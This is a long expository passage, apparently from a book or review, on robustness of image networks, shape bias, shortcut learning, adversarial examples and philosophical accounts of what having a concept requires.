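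Researchers combined about 200 million LAION pictures with ImageNet's training set. For each test sketch, they found the most similar ImageNet picture and removed every LAION picture that resembled the sketch more closely than that one did. This removed 8.3 million pictures and left a training set whose nearest matches to the sketches were no closer than ImageNet's. When they retrained CLIP from scratch on this set, its accuracy at sorting the sketches into 1,000 categories fell from 50.2 to 44.8 per cent. A network trained on ImageNet alone, with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, would be expected to score about 14 per cent on the sketches.

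Near-copies therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage on sketches. But the retrained model had still seen sketches. Its training data no longer had close matches to a test sketch of a dog, for example, but it still had sketches of cats and chairs. CLIP may have learned from these how drawing changes an object's appearance, and combined that with what it learned from photographs of dogs. This would still be generalisation, but an easier kind than recognising objects in an entirely new style of picture. Mayilvahanan and colleagues say they did not measure performance on a truly new style. Doing so would mean removing every sketch from the training data, and it is unclear whether some images, such as a photograph containing a tattoo, count as sketches.

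Another approach is to invent distortions that hardly occur on the web, and *LAION-C* introduced six. One rebuilds a photograph as a mosaic of tiny pictures, another redraws it in bent vertical lines, and a third shifts strips of it sideways and separates the colours. Two cover parts of the object, one with geometric shapes and the other with patches of other images. The last changes the brightness in a checkerboard pattern. These distortions are unusual for people too, so they allow a fairer comparison between people and networks than blur does. Nineteen people had 2.5 seconds to look at each picture and chose among sixteen categories.

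The best of 58 vision models far outperformed the best person on both kinds of covering and on the checkerboard. On the other three distortions, people and models were about level, though people beat every model on the strongest version of the vertical lines. This comparison somewhat favours the models, because the best model was chosen from a group three times as large as the group of people. The models may also have used the background, a possibility raised in the study's discussion. A model that answers "boat" because water is visible between the stickers may not have recognised the boat.

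It is hard to prove that the distortions are new to these models. Some of the evidence is that the models do worse on them than on older distortions, which has the same weakness as judging novelty for people by how badly they do. More direct evidence comes from a standard measure of the difference between two image collections, based on a network's responses to them. By this measure, the new distortions were about 70 from LAION and the older ones about 40.

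Large models still improve a great deal when trained on a particular distortion. One transformer, trained on two billion captioned pictures and then on ImageNet, recognised 24.6 per cent of the objects covered with stickers, 45.2 per cent of the mosaics and 51.2 per cent of the pictures redrawn in vertical lines. After further training on these distortions, it scored 67.4, 80.6 and 93.6 per cent. The ResNet-50 networks of 2018 gained even more from such training, so more data seems to reduce the need to train on distortions but not remove it.

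Some tests of newer models use undistorted images. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) compares models' descriptions of scenes with people's. Older models did much worse than people on images made in-house, while recent multimodal models produced descriptions similar to people's. These images are less likely to overlap with training data from the web. But describing a scene is a different task from naming an object through noise, so this result doesn't show how well the models handle distorted images.

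### Training with an infant's eyesight

Newborns see a blurred world with little colour or contrast. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network would benefit from the same start. They combined measurements of human eyesight from birth to age 25 into a schedule for altering training images, called a developmental visual diet (DVD). Each pass through the training set corresponds to a certain number of months of development, and the images change in three ways as the simulated age increases.

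The first alteration is blur, which decreases as visual acuity improves. For a picture 224 pixels wide, their formula gives a blur with a standard deviation of about 9 pixels for someone with 20/600 vision, who must stand 20 feet away to see what others can see from 600, and about 0.3 pixels for normal 20/20 vision. For colour, each picture is a mixture of its grey and full-colour versions, with the full-colour share growing from none to all.

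To imitate low contrast sensitivity, Lu and colleagues decompose the picture into waves of light and dark and delete those whose power falls below a threshold:

T = P β (1 − C) / max(t/λ, 1)

Here P is the power of the strongest wave, t is the simulated age in months, and C is contrast sensitivity at that age, from 0 to 1. The settings β and λ control how high the threshold starts and how quickly it falls. If β is 0.0001 and C is close to 0, as at birth, the picture loses every wave with less than a ten-thousandth of the strongest wave's power. As C approaches 1, the threshold approaches zero and the whole picture remains.

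They trained ResNet-50 networks on ecoset, which has 1.5 million images in 565 everyday categories. With standard training, the network had a shape bias of 0.34 and an accuracy of 63.0 per cent. The three versions of the diet differ in how fast the simulated age increases. DVD-P, which adds four months per pass, reached a shape bias of 0.70 and a slightly higher accuracy of 65.0 per cent. DVD-B, which adds two months per pass, reached a shape bias of 0.83, but accuracy fell by 4.3 percentage points. DVD-S adds only one month per pass, so it simulates poor eyesight for the longest. Its shape bias was 0.90, about the same as a young child's, but its accuracy was also lower than with standard training. The pattern was similar with only 280,000 images.

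The diet needs no extra photographs, but it does need many repetitions: all the networks went through their training set 300 times, which for ecoset means 450 million image presentations. That is more than the highest estimate for a five-year-old, by the count used earlier to compare networks with children. The standard network was shown just as many, so the number of presentations cannot explain the difference between it and the network trained on the diet.

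Contrast mattered most. In a separate comparison, the full diet gave a shape bias of 0.85, contrast development alone 0.73, blur with colour 0.44, and blur alone 0.41. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the differences are large. Lu and colleagues explain that strong waves carry most of an object's overall structure, while weak ones mostly carry texture. Deleting the weak waves therefore removes the texture cue that standard networks rely on most.

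The order of the images also matters. When Lu and colleagues shuffled the order of the same alterations, the network classified by shape less often. Both networks had trained on the same mixture of clear and degraded pictures, so the mixture alone cannot explain the difference. The cats-and-elephants example covers only which rule is best for a given distribution, not the effect of order. Late in the ordered training, the pictures are nearly clear and texture is available again, yet the network keeps the preference for shape it acquired early on.

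A high shape bias could mean only that the diet made the network worse at using texture, so Lu and colleagues tested the network on pictures of scenes, such as a forest or a market, arranged to form the shape of an object such as a guitar. A standard ResNet-50 named the hidden shape in 8.7 per cent of these pictures, and DVD-S in 36.2 per cent. This suggests that DVD-S learned to combine distant parts of a picture, although it still missed nearly two thirds of the shapes.

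DVD-S also beat several general-purpose models on this test, including GPT-4o (15.2 per cent) and Gemini 2.0 Flash (21.2 per cent). That comparison is weaker than it looks. Lu and colleagues say they told these models to look for the shape, but in the instruction they print, they ask only for one of ImageNet's 1,000 labels, so a model that named something in the scene had followed it. Both models are also old by 2026 standards.

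As objects and faces became more blurred, DVD-B's accuracy roughly matched that of 20 people, while the standard network's dropped sharply. Blur was the distortion on which people still outperformed networks in 2021, but the diet includes it, so this is not an out-of-distribution test for DVD-B. Noise, rain and snow are better tests because the diet does not include them. When these distortions were strong, DVD-B was about twice as accurate as the standard network. Lu and colleagues did not compare it with people on these, so how much of the human advantage remains is unknown.

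### Video from a child's head, and built-in filters

In *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea without labels. Their training method moves from grey images to colour and from blurred images to sharp, and it encourages a network to respond similarly to neighbouring frames of a video, which usually show the same object from a slightly different angle. They trained networks on videos of single objects, then fitted a simple classifier to the networks' responses and tested it on corrupted frames.

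The order of the training stages mattered again. On an error score where lower is better, a network trained on images that gradually gained colour scored 84.8. Shuffling the stages gave 87.3, full colour throughout gave 90.8, and going from colour to grey gave 94.1. Combining colour, blur and continuity lowered the score to 72.0, much better than any of them alone.

Cai and colleagues also used about 35,000 frames from a camera worn on a young child's head. The networks spent the first 30 per cent of their training on the infant diet and the rest on ordinary images, still with the preference for continuity. This schedule beat standard training on both clean and corrupted frames from the child's video in all four combinations of network design and training method. The gains were less consistent on ImageNet. Two of the four networks did slightly worse than their standard counterparts on clean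 photographs, and one of those two did no better on corrupted ones.

Shape bias rose by 0.1 to 9.3 percentage points, far less than in Lu and colleagues' experiments. This may be because Cai and colleagues' diet leaves out contrast. However, they tested only three categories and calculated shape bias differently, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

Both groups relate their results to people born with cataracts. A child who first sees patterns after surgery may start with sharper eyesight than a newborn and so miss the coarsest stage. That could help explain why such patients have lasting trouble with the arrangement of facial features. The simulations make this explanation more plausible by showing that a coarse start can have lasting effects in a network, but they cannot show that the same happens in a baby.

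Orhan and Lake (2024) showed that networks can learn useful visual features from a child's head-camera video without strong built-in assumptions. Cai and colleagues object that earlier work of this kind left out infants' poor acuity and weak colour vision and mostly tested clean images. Training a network on what a child sees may therefore not be enough to give it a child's robustness.

Another option is to build part of the visual system into the network. Evans, Malhotra and Bowers, cited by Geirhos and colleagues, gave small networks fixed Gabor filters, which respond to stripes of a particular width and angle, much like cells in the first visual area of the brain. They report that the networks generalised better and were more resistant to noise. Training never changes these filters, so they are more like a product of evolution than of experience. The results show that a network can gain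 some robustness from what it starts with, as well as from the number and order of the images it sees.

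## When a failed test shows missing knowledge

The experiment with rotated objects showed that a short glimpse can hide what people know. Premise 3 assumes that nothing comparable happens to networks, so their failures show that they lack knowledge. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) argues that researchers who compare people with machines hardly ever check this assumption.

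### Performance and competence

Firestone takes the distinction from the linguist Noam Chomsky. A native English speaker sometimes says "swimmed" by mistake, or gets lost in a sentence with several nested clauses. The speaker knows the grammar, and these errors come from lapses of attention and limits on memory. When the same person fails to understand Mandarin, it is because they don't know the language.

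A failed test does not show why the subject failed, so psychologists remove the suspected obstacle and test again. Babies who drop their toys may know nothing about gravity, or they may just have poor control of their hands. When experimenters showed babies puppet shows instead, the babies stared longer at objects that floated without support, which suggests they expect things to fall. Chimpanzees do not learn to speak, but their vocal tracts could be the reason, so researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky, who grew up with a human family. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which made it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

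Firestone suggests treating networks the same way. Researchers can give a machine human limits, for example by passing its images through a model of the eye. They can also give people a machine's limits, such as having to choose one of the 1,000 labels available to an ImageNet network, which don't include "a teapot that looks like a golf ball".

Sometimes a fair test needs different images for people and machines. Ullman and colleagues, whose study Firestone describes, cropped photographs to small patches. People's accuracy fell sharply once a patch shrank below a critical size, while networks' accuracy declined gradually. The researchers concluded that people recognise objects in a fundamentally different way from networks. But they had used people's responses to select the patches. When Funke and colleagues selected patches using a network's responses, the network's accuracy fell sharply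 too.

By these standards, the experiments with noisy photographs were fairly good tests, because people and networks chose from the same answers and people saw each image only briefly. However, the human eye blurs fine detail, and this limit might still matter. Firestone suggests that networks with human eyesight would be less sensitive to the patterns that noise disrupts. The infant-eyesight experiment by Lu and colleagues supports this, since that training made a ResNet-50 about twice as accurate under strong noise.

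### When an excuse is too easy

Training with an infant's eyesight produced a new network, however, so the result shows that the design can learn to cope with noise, not that the standard network already could. Firestone overlooks this difference when he discusses shape bias. Networks trained on pictures with misleading textures classify by shape, and he infers that networks could always do this but had no need to until their training required it. But being able to learn a skill doesn't mean already having it, just as an English speaker who could learn Mandarin doesn't already know it.

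If retraining a whole network counts as removing an obstacle, people can excuse almost any failure, and no evidence could support premise 3. A stricter rule is to accept an excuse only if someone can name the obstacle, remove it, and improve the network's performance without teaching it the knowledge being tested. A system that lacks the knowledge should still fail when given the same help. Firestone agrees that some failures have no such excuse, and gives the example of standard convolutional networks' difficulty in judging whether two shapes are the same.

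Critics can also be too strict with machines. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Buckner warns against "anthropofabulation", scoring nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of human competence. A critic makes this mistake by attributing people's errors to haste but every error by a network to ignorance.

### Shape inside networks that follow texture

One way to apply the stricter rule is to look for the missing knowledge inside the network. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, did this with cue-conflict images, such as the cat with elephant skin. They froze networks trained on ImageNet, recorded their internal responses to each image, and trained a linear classifier to name the shape from those responses. A linear classifier only multiplies each response by a weight and sums the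 results, so it can do little processing of its own.

In one test, a ResNet-50 named the shape in 13.5 per cent of cue-conflict images and the texture in 48.2 per cent. Yet the linear classifier, using the responses of the network's last convolutional layer, named the shape 66.2 per cent of the time, compared with 6.25 per cent for guessing. With AlexNet, an older convolutional network, the classifier scored 77.9 per cent on shape and 65.6 per cent on texture. Shape was harder to decode from the layers after that, which suggests that the final stages of these networks discard some shape information.

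A decoder might recover an object's shape even from a network that has learned nothing about shape, because every image contains the shape and a powerful enough decoder could find it in the raw pixels. Islam and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, therefore included an untrained network for comparison. They trained a small decoder to mark the object's silhouette from a frozen network's responses, and scored its overlap with the true silhouette. The score was 58.0 for a ResNet-50 with random weights, 79.8 for one trained on ImageNet, and 82.2 when the whole network was trained for the task. ImageNet training therefore closed about 90 per cent of the gap between the lowest and highest scores.

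A ResNet-50 trained on pictures with altered textures has a much higher shape bias but scored slightly lower, at 76.4. By this measure, it relied more on shape without containing more information about silhouettes. Another measure in the same study gave the opposite result. Islam and colleagues estimated that shape accounts for 536 of this network's 2,048 final responses, compared with 349 in the standard network.

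*Emergence of Shape Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks through Activation Sparsity* (2023) reports that switching off all but the strongest responses in trained networks raised their shape bias, even without further training. The researchers propose that strong responses carry an object's structure while weak ones mostly carry texture. Part of the rise could reflect worse use of texture, but the networks cannot have gained new knowledge of shape.

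### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, used such neglected features to repair networks that had learned shortcuts. One of their tests uses images of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. The network has to say whether the bird is a waterbird or a landbird, and in 95 per cent of the training images the background matches the bird. Their procedure has five steps:

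1. Take a ResNet-50 that has already trained on ImageNet, and train it on the bird images in the usual way.
2. Remove the final layer and freeze the rest. The frozen part turns each image into a list of 2,048 numbers, h, which are its features.
3. Assemble a small set of other images in which each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water, so that the background no longer helps.
4. Fit a new final layer to this set. It calculates the probability of a waterbird as 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)), where w holds one weight for each feature and b is a bias. A penalty on large weights pushes many of them to zero, which drops features that do not help.
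5. Repeat step 4 ten times with different balanced samples and average the weights.

They tested the result separately on each combination of bird and background, and reported the accuracy for the worst one. They did the same with photographs of celebrities, where the task was to tell blond hair from other colours. Only 1 per cent of those photographs show blond men, so a network can do well by relying on gender. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

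| | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| Hair colour | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |

Both averages, which weight each group by its share of the training images, fell. This is as expected from the cats-and-elephants example, because the shortcut helps when images resemble the training set. The new layer has about 2,000 of the network's roughly 25 million adjustable weights, so nearly everything the repaired network uses was there before the repair.

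The balanced images still taught the new layer something. Another result avoids this objection because it involved no retraining. A network trained only on images whose background matched the bird scored 38.4 per cent on its worst group. When Kirichenko and colleagues tested it on the same test birds against plain grey, its worst-group score rose to 94 per cent, almost equal to the 95.5 per cent of a network trained only on birds against grey. Since removing the misleading background was enough to raise the score, the low score was not due to missing knowledge of birds. Much of that knowledge may have come from ImageNet, which contains many photographs of birds.

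To rule out this kind of help, Kirichenko and colleagues also trained small networks from scratch on images with two halves. The top half showed a 0 or a 1, and the bottom half, which determined the correct label, showed a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. When the top half always matched the label in training, the networks used only the top half and got every image wrong in the worst group of test images. With a new final layer, the network trained on 7s and 9s scored 99 per cent.

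A control experiment makes that figure less impressive. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on the top halves alone, then fitted a new final layer using the full images. These networks had never needed to learn about the bottom half, but they reached 92.5 per cent on 7s and 9s, 92.1 on clothes and 61.4 on vehicles. Networks trained on both halves did no better on clothes and vehicles, so there is no evidence that they had learned the neglected feature. Networks trained on both halves did do better on all three tasks when the top half had matched in only 99 or 95 per cent of training images, so a few exceptions were enough for a network to learn a feature that it then mostly ignored.

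Later work by Izmailov and colleagues, cited by Kirichenko and colleagues, supported these results, finding that the features from ordinary training were about as good as those from methods designed to prevent shortcuts. But Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined last-layer retraining on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and concluded that it can improve accuracy on the worst-performing group but remains susceptible to shortcuts.

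Retraining the last layer also has a limited effect on the preference for texture. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet network on pictures with altered textures, and its shape bias rose from 21.4 to 34.0 per cent. Training the whole network on those pictures gives a shape bias of 81.4 per cent. So either most of the preference for texture comes from earlier layers, or the information about shape is lost before the last layer, as Hermann and colleagues' results suggest.

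### Why noise is different

These results support the view that a failure caused by a shortcut doesn't show missing knowledge. A waterbird on land is visible, and the network has features that respond to it, but the background has more influence on the output. Noise may instead destroy the features, because it changes the pixels that every filter takes as input.

The edge filter described earlier, which has −1 down its left column and 1 down its right, shows how this can happen. When a photograph's contrast is 30 per cent, the brightest and darkest pixels differ by 0.3, so the sharpest possible edge gives a response of 3 × 0.3 = 0.9. Uniform noise between −w and w has a variance of w²/3 at each pixel. The filter combines six noisy pixels, so its response has a standard deviation of √(6w²/3), or about 1.4w, which is about 0.5 when w is 0.35. The filter will then often respond to a blank wall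 as strongly as to a moderate edge. Later layers might average out some of this noise, but nothing in their training required them to learn how.

A retrained last layer can only use the features that earlier layers pass to it. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer on a mixture of ordinary pictures and pictures with altered textures, accuracy on a standard set of corrupted photographs rose only from 39.8 to 40.7 per cent. This is weak evidence about noise, since they did not retrain it on noisy pictures. Lee and colleagues found that the best layers to retrain depend on how the images have changed. For corrupted images, retraining the first few layers worked best, which fits the idea that the damage happens early in the network.

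Premise 3 is therefore more plausible for noise than for shortcuts. A standard ImageNet network seems to lack something it needs to recognise objects in heavy noise. But that may be an edge detector that tolerates noise, which is not specific to dogs. A short-sighted person who has lost their glasses also lacks something they need to see a dog clearly, but they still have the concept of a dog.

### Adversarial examples

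Failures on adversarial examples are harder to excuse. The network recognised the original image, and the change is often too small to see, so it does not hide the object. Firestone notes that some of these changes are smaller than one step of brightness on an ordinary display, so the screen cannot show them to a person.

Goodfellow and colleagues explained in 2014 how such a small change could matter. Suppose part of a network multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Someone who knows the weights can raise every input with a positive weight by a tiny amount ε and lower every input with a negative weight by the same amount. The total then rises by εnm, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight. A colour picture 224 pixels wide and high has 150,528 inputs. If ε is 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale, the total rises by about 590 times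 m. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If the weights are all about equally large, random changes typically shift the total by only 1.5 times m.

This explains how many small changes add up, but not why the network gives weight to such patterns. Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that the patterns predict the label. They altered training images imperceptibly so that a network mistook, say, a dog for a cat, and relabelled each image with the network's wrong answer. The labels looked wrong to people, but a new network trained only on these images classified unaltered photographs far better than chance. The alterations must therefore have contained something that also occurs in real photographs of cats.

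If Ilyas and colleagues are right, a network misclassifies an adversarial example because it uses evidence that people cannot see, and someone has altered the image to fake that evidence. The error therefore does not simply show that the network lacks knowledge of cats. Buckner allows for this too, but asks whether the features belong to the world or are artefacts of how networks process images. He compares them to lens flare, which is produced by the camera but still reliably indicates a bright light. Predictive success therefore cannot settle whether a network has found a hidden property of cats or a by-product of its own processing.

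Some experiments suggest that people respond to these patterns too. Elsayed and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, put a model of the retina in front of several networks and looked for changes that would fool them all. To make the networks mistake a cat for a dog, they had to add features that look somewhat dog-like to people. People who saw the altered picture only briefly tended to call it a dog. This suggests that part of the difference between people and networks comes from the eye rather than later processing. The experiment does not show that people are vulnerable to invisible changes, because these changes were visible.

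In *Humans Can Decipher Adversarial Images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) studied images that look meaningless but that networks confidently label as familiar objects. When people had to choose from labels available to the network, they picked the network's label more often than chance. One image has rows of black, white and grey segments, and "crossword puzzle" is a reasonable answer if the alternatives are "bagel" and "starfish". A network that gives this answer may not have mistaken the pattern for a crossword, since it has no label for an image that only resembles one.

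In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers reanalysed Zhou and Firestone's data and ran five more experiments. Agreement between people and networks in the original data was above chance, but much weaker and more variable than Zhou and Firestone had reported, and it depended on which images and alternative labels people saw. Some standard methods of making adversarial images produced no agreement at all. The limited choice of labels therefore accounts for some of the networks' strange answers, but not all.

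### Images that only the network recognises

In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) makes a large change to a picture that preserves a network's answer, whereas the usual method makes a small change that alters it. At each of 60 steps, his algorithm adjusts the picture to lower the network's loss on the correct label. If the picture is still closer than a set distance to the original, the algorithm pushes it further away. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values.

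He used small colour photographs, 32 pixels wide, of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. At the largest distance, 16, a typical pixel value changes by about 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, and many objects look like coloured noise. A ResNet-18 still labelled every picture correctly, with almost complete confidence. People recognised 85 per cent of the original pictures but only 8 per cent of the most altered ones, for which they answered "cannot tell" on 83 per cent of trials.

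The human figures come from five participants, and the 8 per cent is one correct answer out of twelve. The network's perfect score was guaranteed, because Borji kept only the images it still classified correctly. So the experiment does not show that the network is good at recognising degraded photographs in general. A second network, of a different design, recognised just under half of the most altered images, so much of what the first network responded to was specific to it.

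Still, these images don't show that the five participants lack the concept of a truck, or that the ResNet-18 has a better one. The pictures were tailored to a network, and the same caution should apply when a network fails on pictures chosen because people find them easy. The experiment also shows that a correct label can be poor evidence of competence.

### Success with the wrong features

Dimitriadis and Samothrakis (2025) make a similar point in *Out-of-distribution generalisation is hard*. They gave networks a picture of a coloured object on a black background and an instruction to move it in one of two directions. The network had to produce the resulting picture. There were two shapes, two colours and two directions, which made eight combinations, and the networks trained on four of them. Three of the other four differed from a trained combination in only one respect, and the last differed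 from every trained combination in at least two.

A standard convolutional network soon got all the familiar combinations right. It produced a correct picture for at most 10 per cent of the closer unfamiliar cases, and it never succeeded on the furthest combination. In the closer cases, it usually drew the right object but moved it in the wrong direction. A network that Dimitriadis and Samothrakis designed for the task scored 100 per cent on every combination. It built each new picture by copying pixels from the old one, and its design encouraged it to copy whole rows and columns.

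The researchers checked which pixels the network copied and confirmed that it moved rows and columns and did not treat the object as a unit. When they trained the same design to rotate objects, it solved some of the cases closer to its training data but did not generalise to the furthest. They conclude that a network can get near-perfect results outside its training distribution because a built-in bias happens to suit the test, without understanding objects or actions.

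"Wrong features" may be too harsh a description of the first result. Copying every pixel five places to the left is a correct way to move a picture, whatever the object's shape or colour, so ignoring both was correct. The failure on rotation came from a separately trained network, so it does not show a flaw in the rule for moving objects. But it does show that success on one kind of unfamiliar image need not come from an ability that would help with another, so the first test is not enough to infer a general grasp of objects.

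Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, extend this criticism to claims that networks see as people do. Such claims often rest on how well a network predicts people's answers or brain activity. Bowers and colleagues object that these comparisons mostly use sets of images in which many features vary together, so a network can predict human responses while using different features from the ones people use. In the cats-and-elephants example, a person who always followed shape and a network that always followed texture would agree on 89.2 per cent of the training images, but on none of the images where shape and texture conflict. Bowers and colleagues therefore want researchers to vary one feature at a time, as psychologists do, and they argue that networks explain almost none of the results of such experiments on people.

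Brain-Score ranks models by how well they match measurements of brains and behaviour. CORnet-S had the highest Brain-Score of any model when Hermann and colleagues tested it on cue-conflict images, but its shape bias was 20.3 per cent, far below people's. Firestone objects to the ranking because a small child would probably get a low score for behaviour, despite having a human brain.

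## What it takes to have a concept

Even if a network's failure on noisy photographs shows that it lacks something, it may lack only something as modest as an edge detector that tolerates noise. Premise 4 links the failure to a missing concept by claiming that anyone who has the concept of a dog can recognise dogs through the kinds of change that people ordinarily cope with. Philosophers have long argued about what it takes to have a concept, and their accounts differ so much that it helps to try each one on the same four cases.

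### Four cases

One of the ResNet-50 networks described earlier was trained on photographs with salt-and-pepper noise. It recognises dogs in photographs with that noise but is near chance when the noise is uniform.

In *Complex Visual Concept in the Pigeon*, Herrnstein and Loveland (1964) gave pigeons food for pecking when a photograph contained a person. The people varied in age, clothing and posture, and trees or cars partly hid some of them. The pigeons learned to sort the photographs, including ones they had never seen, and Herrnstein and Loveland credited them with a concept. The new photographs were the same general sort as the old ones, so by the standards applied to networks, the pigeons passed an in-distribution test.

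Visual agnosia is an inability to recognise things by sight that is caused by brain damage rather than poor eyesight. In 1992, Behrmann, Winocur and Moscovitch described a patient, C.K., who could draw objects from memory in detail but could not recognise them when he saw them, and later failed to recognise his own drawings. Someone with this condition may still be able to recognise a dog by its bark and explain what dogs are.

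The philosopher Hilary Putnam admitted in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975) that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. He knew that they were different kinds of tree and that other people could tell them apart.

Taken literally, premise 4 implies that a person with agnosia lacks the concept of a dog and that Putnam lacked the concept of an elm. That is hard to accept, because a person with agnosia who complains that the neighbour's dog keeps them awake seems to be thinking about a dog.

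### Sorting, and noticing mistakes

On the least demanding account, having a concept means sorting things reliably. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, describes a contrast drawn by the philosopher Elisabeth Camp. Philosophers have traditionally tied concepts to language, while psychologists credit any animal with concepts if it responds systematically and appropriately to different things. The pigeon meets the psychologists' standard, and so does the network for some kinds of noise. The person with agnosia meets it only by using other senses, and Putnam does not meet it.

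This account is too generous in one way, since an automatic door with an electric eye also responds differently to people and to empty space. Good sorting can rest on a trivial feature. When D'Amato and Van Sant (1988) taught monkeys to pick out photographs of people, some of the pictures the monkeys wrongly chose contained a patch of red, such as a piece of watermelon.

The account also leaves open how wide a range of conditions the sorting has to cover, which is the subject of premise 4. People fail under strong enough blur or noise, so the range must have limits, but the idea of reliable sorting doesn't determine where they are. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, avoids a sharp limit by treating having a concept as a matter of degree. A child who can add positive numbers but not negative ones has learned addition to some extent. By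 the same reasoning, a network that fails on uniform noise has the concept of a dog less fully than a person does, which is a much weaker claim than premise 5.

In *Animal Concepts Revisited* (1999), Colin Allen thinks it is reasonable to credit an animal with a concept of some kind of thing if it can tell some examples from some non-examples, detect some of its own mistakes, and learn to sort better as a result. An animal that discovers that something it took for a dog isn't one must, unlike the automatic door, have some grasp of the difference between being a dog and looking like one.

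The person with agnosia easily meets these conditions, since they can touch the animal and find out that they were wrong. Putnam could find out by checking a field guide. The pigeon gets no food after a wrong peck and its performance improves, but it may simply be learning from reward, without noticing that it mistook a lamp post for a person. The experiment was not designed to distinguish these two possibilities.

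The network does worst at detecting its own errors. During training, labels and an algorithm outside the network identify them, and once training ends, it has no way of discovering new ones. The 2018 study showed that its confidence is an unreliable warning of error. For Allen, then, the problem is that the network cannot detect its failures on noise. This does not prove that it lacks the concept, because his conditions are for deciding when it is reasonable to attribute a concept, not for ruling one out.

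### Concepts that combine

Other accounts hold that nothing can have just one concept. Albert Newen and Andreas Bartels developed theirs in 2007 from studies of Alex, a grey parrot trained by the psychologist Irene Pepperberg. According to Boge, Alex could say whether two objects were the same or different in some respect, such as colour or shape, even if he had never seen them before. Newen and Bartels conclude that having a concept requires a "minimal semantic net". To have the concept of red, Alex needs the concept of at least one other colour, and concepts of at least two contrasting properties of another sort, such as round and square. He must be able to combine colours with shapes, but not one colour with another. His representations must also go beyond responses to whatever is in front of him.

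The pigeon can only peck or not peck, which cannot show any of this. The network's sixteen possible answers all lie on one dimension. It can output "dog" or "cat" but cannot report that the dog is brown or that the picture is grainy. The two people clearly have such a net. Putnam could think of an elm as tall or diseased and contrast it with a beech. His inability to identify elms counts against him somewhat, because Newen and Bartels also want concepts to help their owner identify things again.

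Gareth Evans's generality constraint, from *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), is stricter. Anyone who can think that *a* is F and that *b* is G must also be able to think that *a* is G and that *b* is F, as long as the combination makes sense. Someone who can think that Rex is hungry and that Tom is asleep must be able to think that Rex is asleep. Evans's reason is that each part of a thought draws on an ability that the thinker can use in other thoughts. If a creature could think "Rex is hungry" only as an unbroken whole, no part of its thought would be a concept of Rex or of hunger.

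This constraint does not require recognition, so both people meet it. The network does not meet it, although it can give any of its sixteen labels to any image, as if thinking "this is a dog" or "this is a chair". It cannot think of the same image again under another description, or think about anything except the image someone has given it to process.

Peter Carruthers argued in 2009 that Evans asks too much, and that even insects can have concepts. In his weaker version, a concept must be able to combine with some other concepts, but need not combine with all of them. Honeybees represent the direction and distance of a place and what is there, such as nectar or water, and they combine these in many ways to guide their flight. The pigeon may also qualify. Boge reports an example of Camp's in which a dog treats another dog sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat. If a pigeon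 similarly treats people as a source of food in one place and a danger in another, it has something like a concept of a person, but this would come from its wider behaviour rather than its skill with photographs.

A classifier may represent properties not covered by its labels, so its answers are not the only evidence of which concepts it has. Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, looked for such properties inside five image networks, three pretrained and two trained from scratch. They drew pictures in 18 classes with invented names. Each class combined one of three layouts, one of three shapes and one of two kinds of edge, so that a "dax", for example, had smooth ovals in a horizontal arrangement. They then trained linear classifiers to identify a single property, such as the layout, from a network's internal responses.

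A classifier that learned the layouts from three classes that differed only in layout was right about 75 per cent of the time on classes it had not seen, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. Accuracy was higher when it learned from 15 of the 18 classes. The networks therefore seem to represent "vertical" in much the same way whether the shapes are ovals or rectangles. Lovering and Pavlick could also remove information about layout, shape or edge from the networks' responses while mostly preserving information about the other two. These results are signs of the separable dimensions that Newen and Bartels ask for.

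All five networks did badly on the last test. If a network uses "horizontal" to decide that a picture shows a dax, removing "horizontal" should leave it unable to tell a dax from a similar class with another layout. But after the removal, the networks still identified the layout far more often than chance. They represented concepts such as "horizontal", but did not seem to use them to name whole classes. Lovering and Pavlick note that the removal method may be at fault, because it took out only one linear direction at a time.

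Results like these are more relevant to Evans's constraint than results on noise, because noise is not a property that a thinker needs to combine with "dog" in order to think about dogs. An experiment by Dimitriadis and Samothrakis is also more relevant. In it, a convolutional network failed on new combinations of a familiar shape, colour and direction. Such combinations are outside the training distribution, and the failure suggests that the network had not separated the properties from each other.

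### Reasons and abilities

Christopher Peacocke's *A Study of Concepts* (1992) identifies each concept by what a thinker must do to have it. To have the concept *and*, a thinker must find it compelling, without needing a further reason, to move from "it is cold" and "it is dark" to "it is cold and dark", and back again. To have a concept closely tied to perception, such as *square*, a thinker must be willing to judge that something is square because it looks square. They must also understand that an object nobody is looking at is square if it has the same shape as things that look square.

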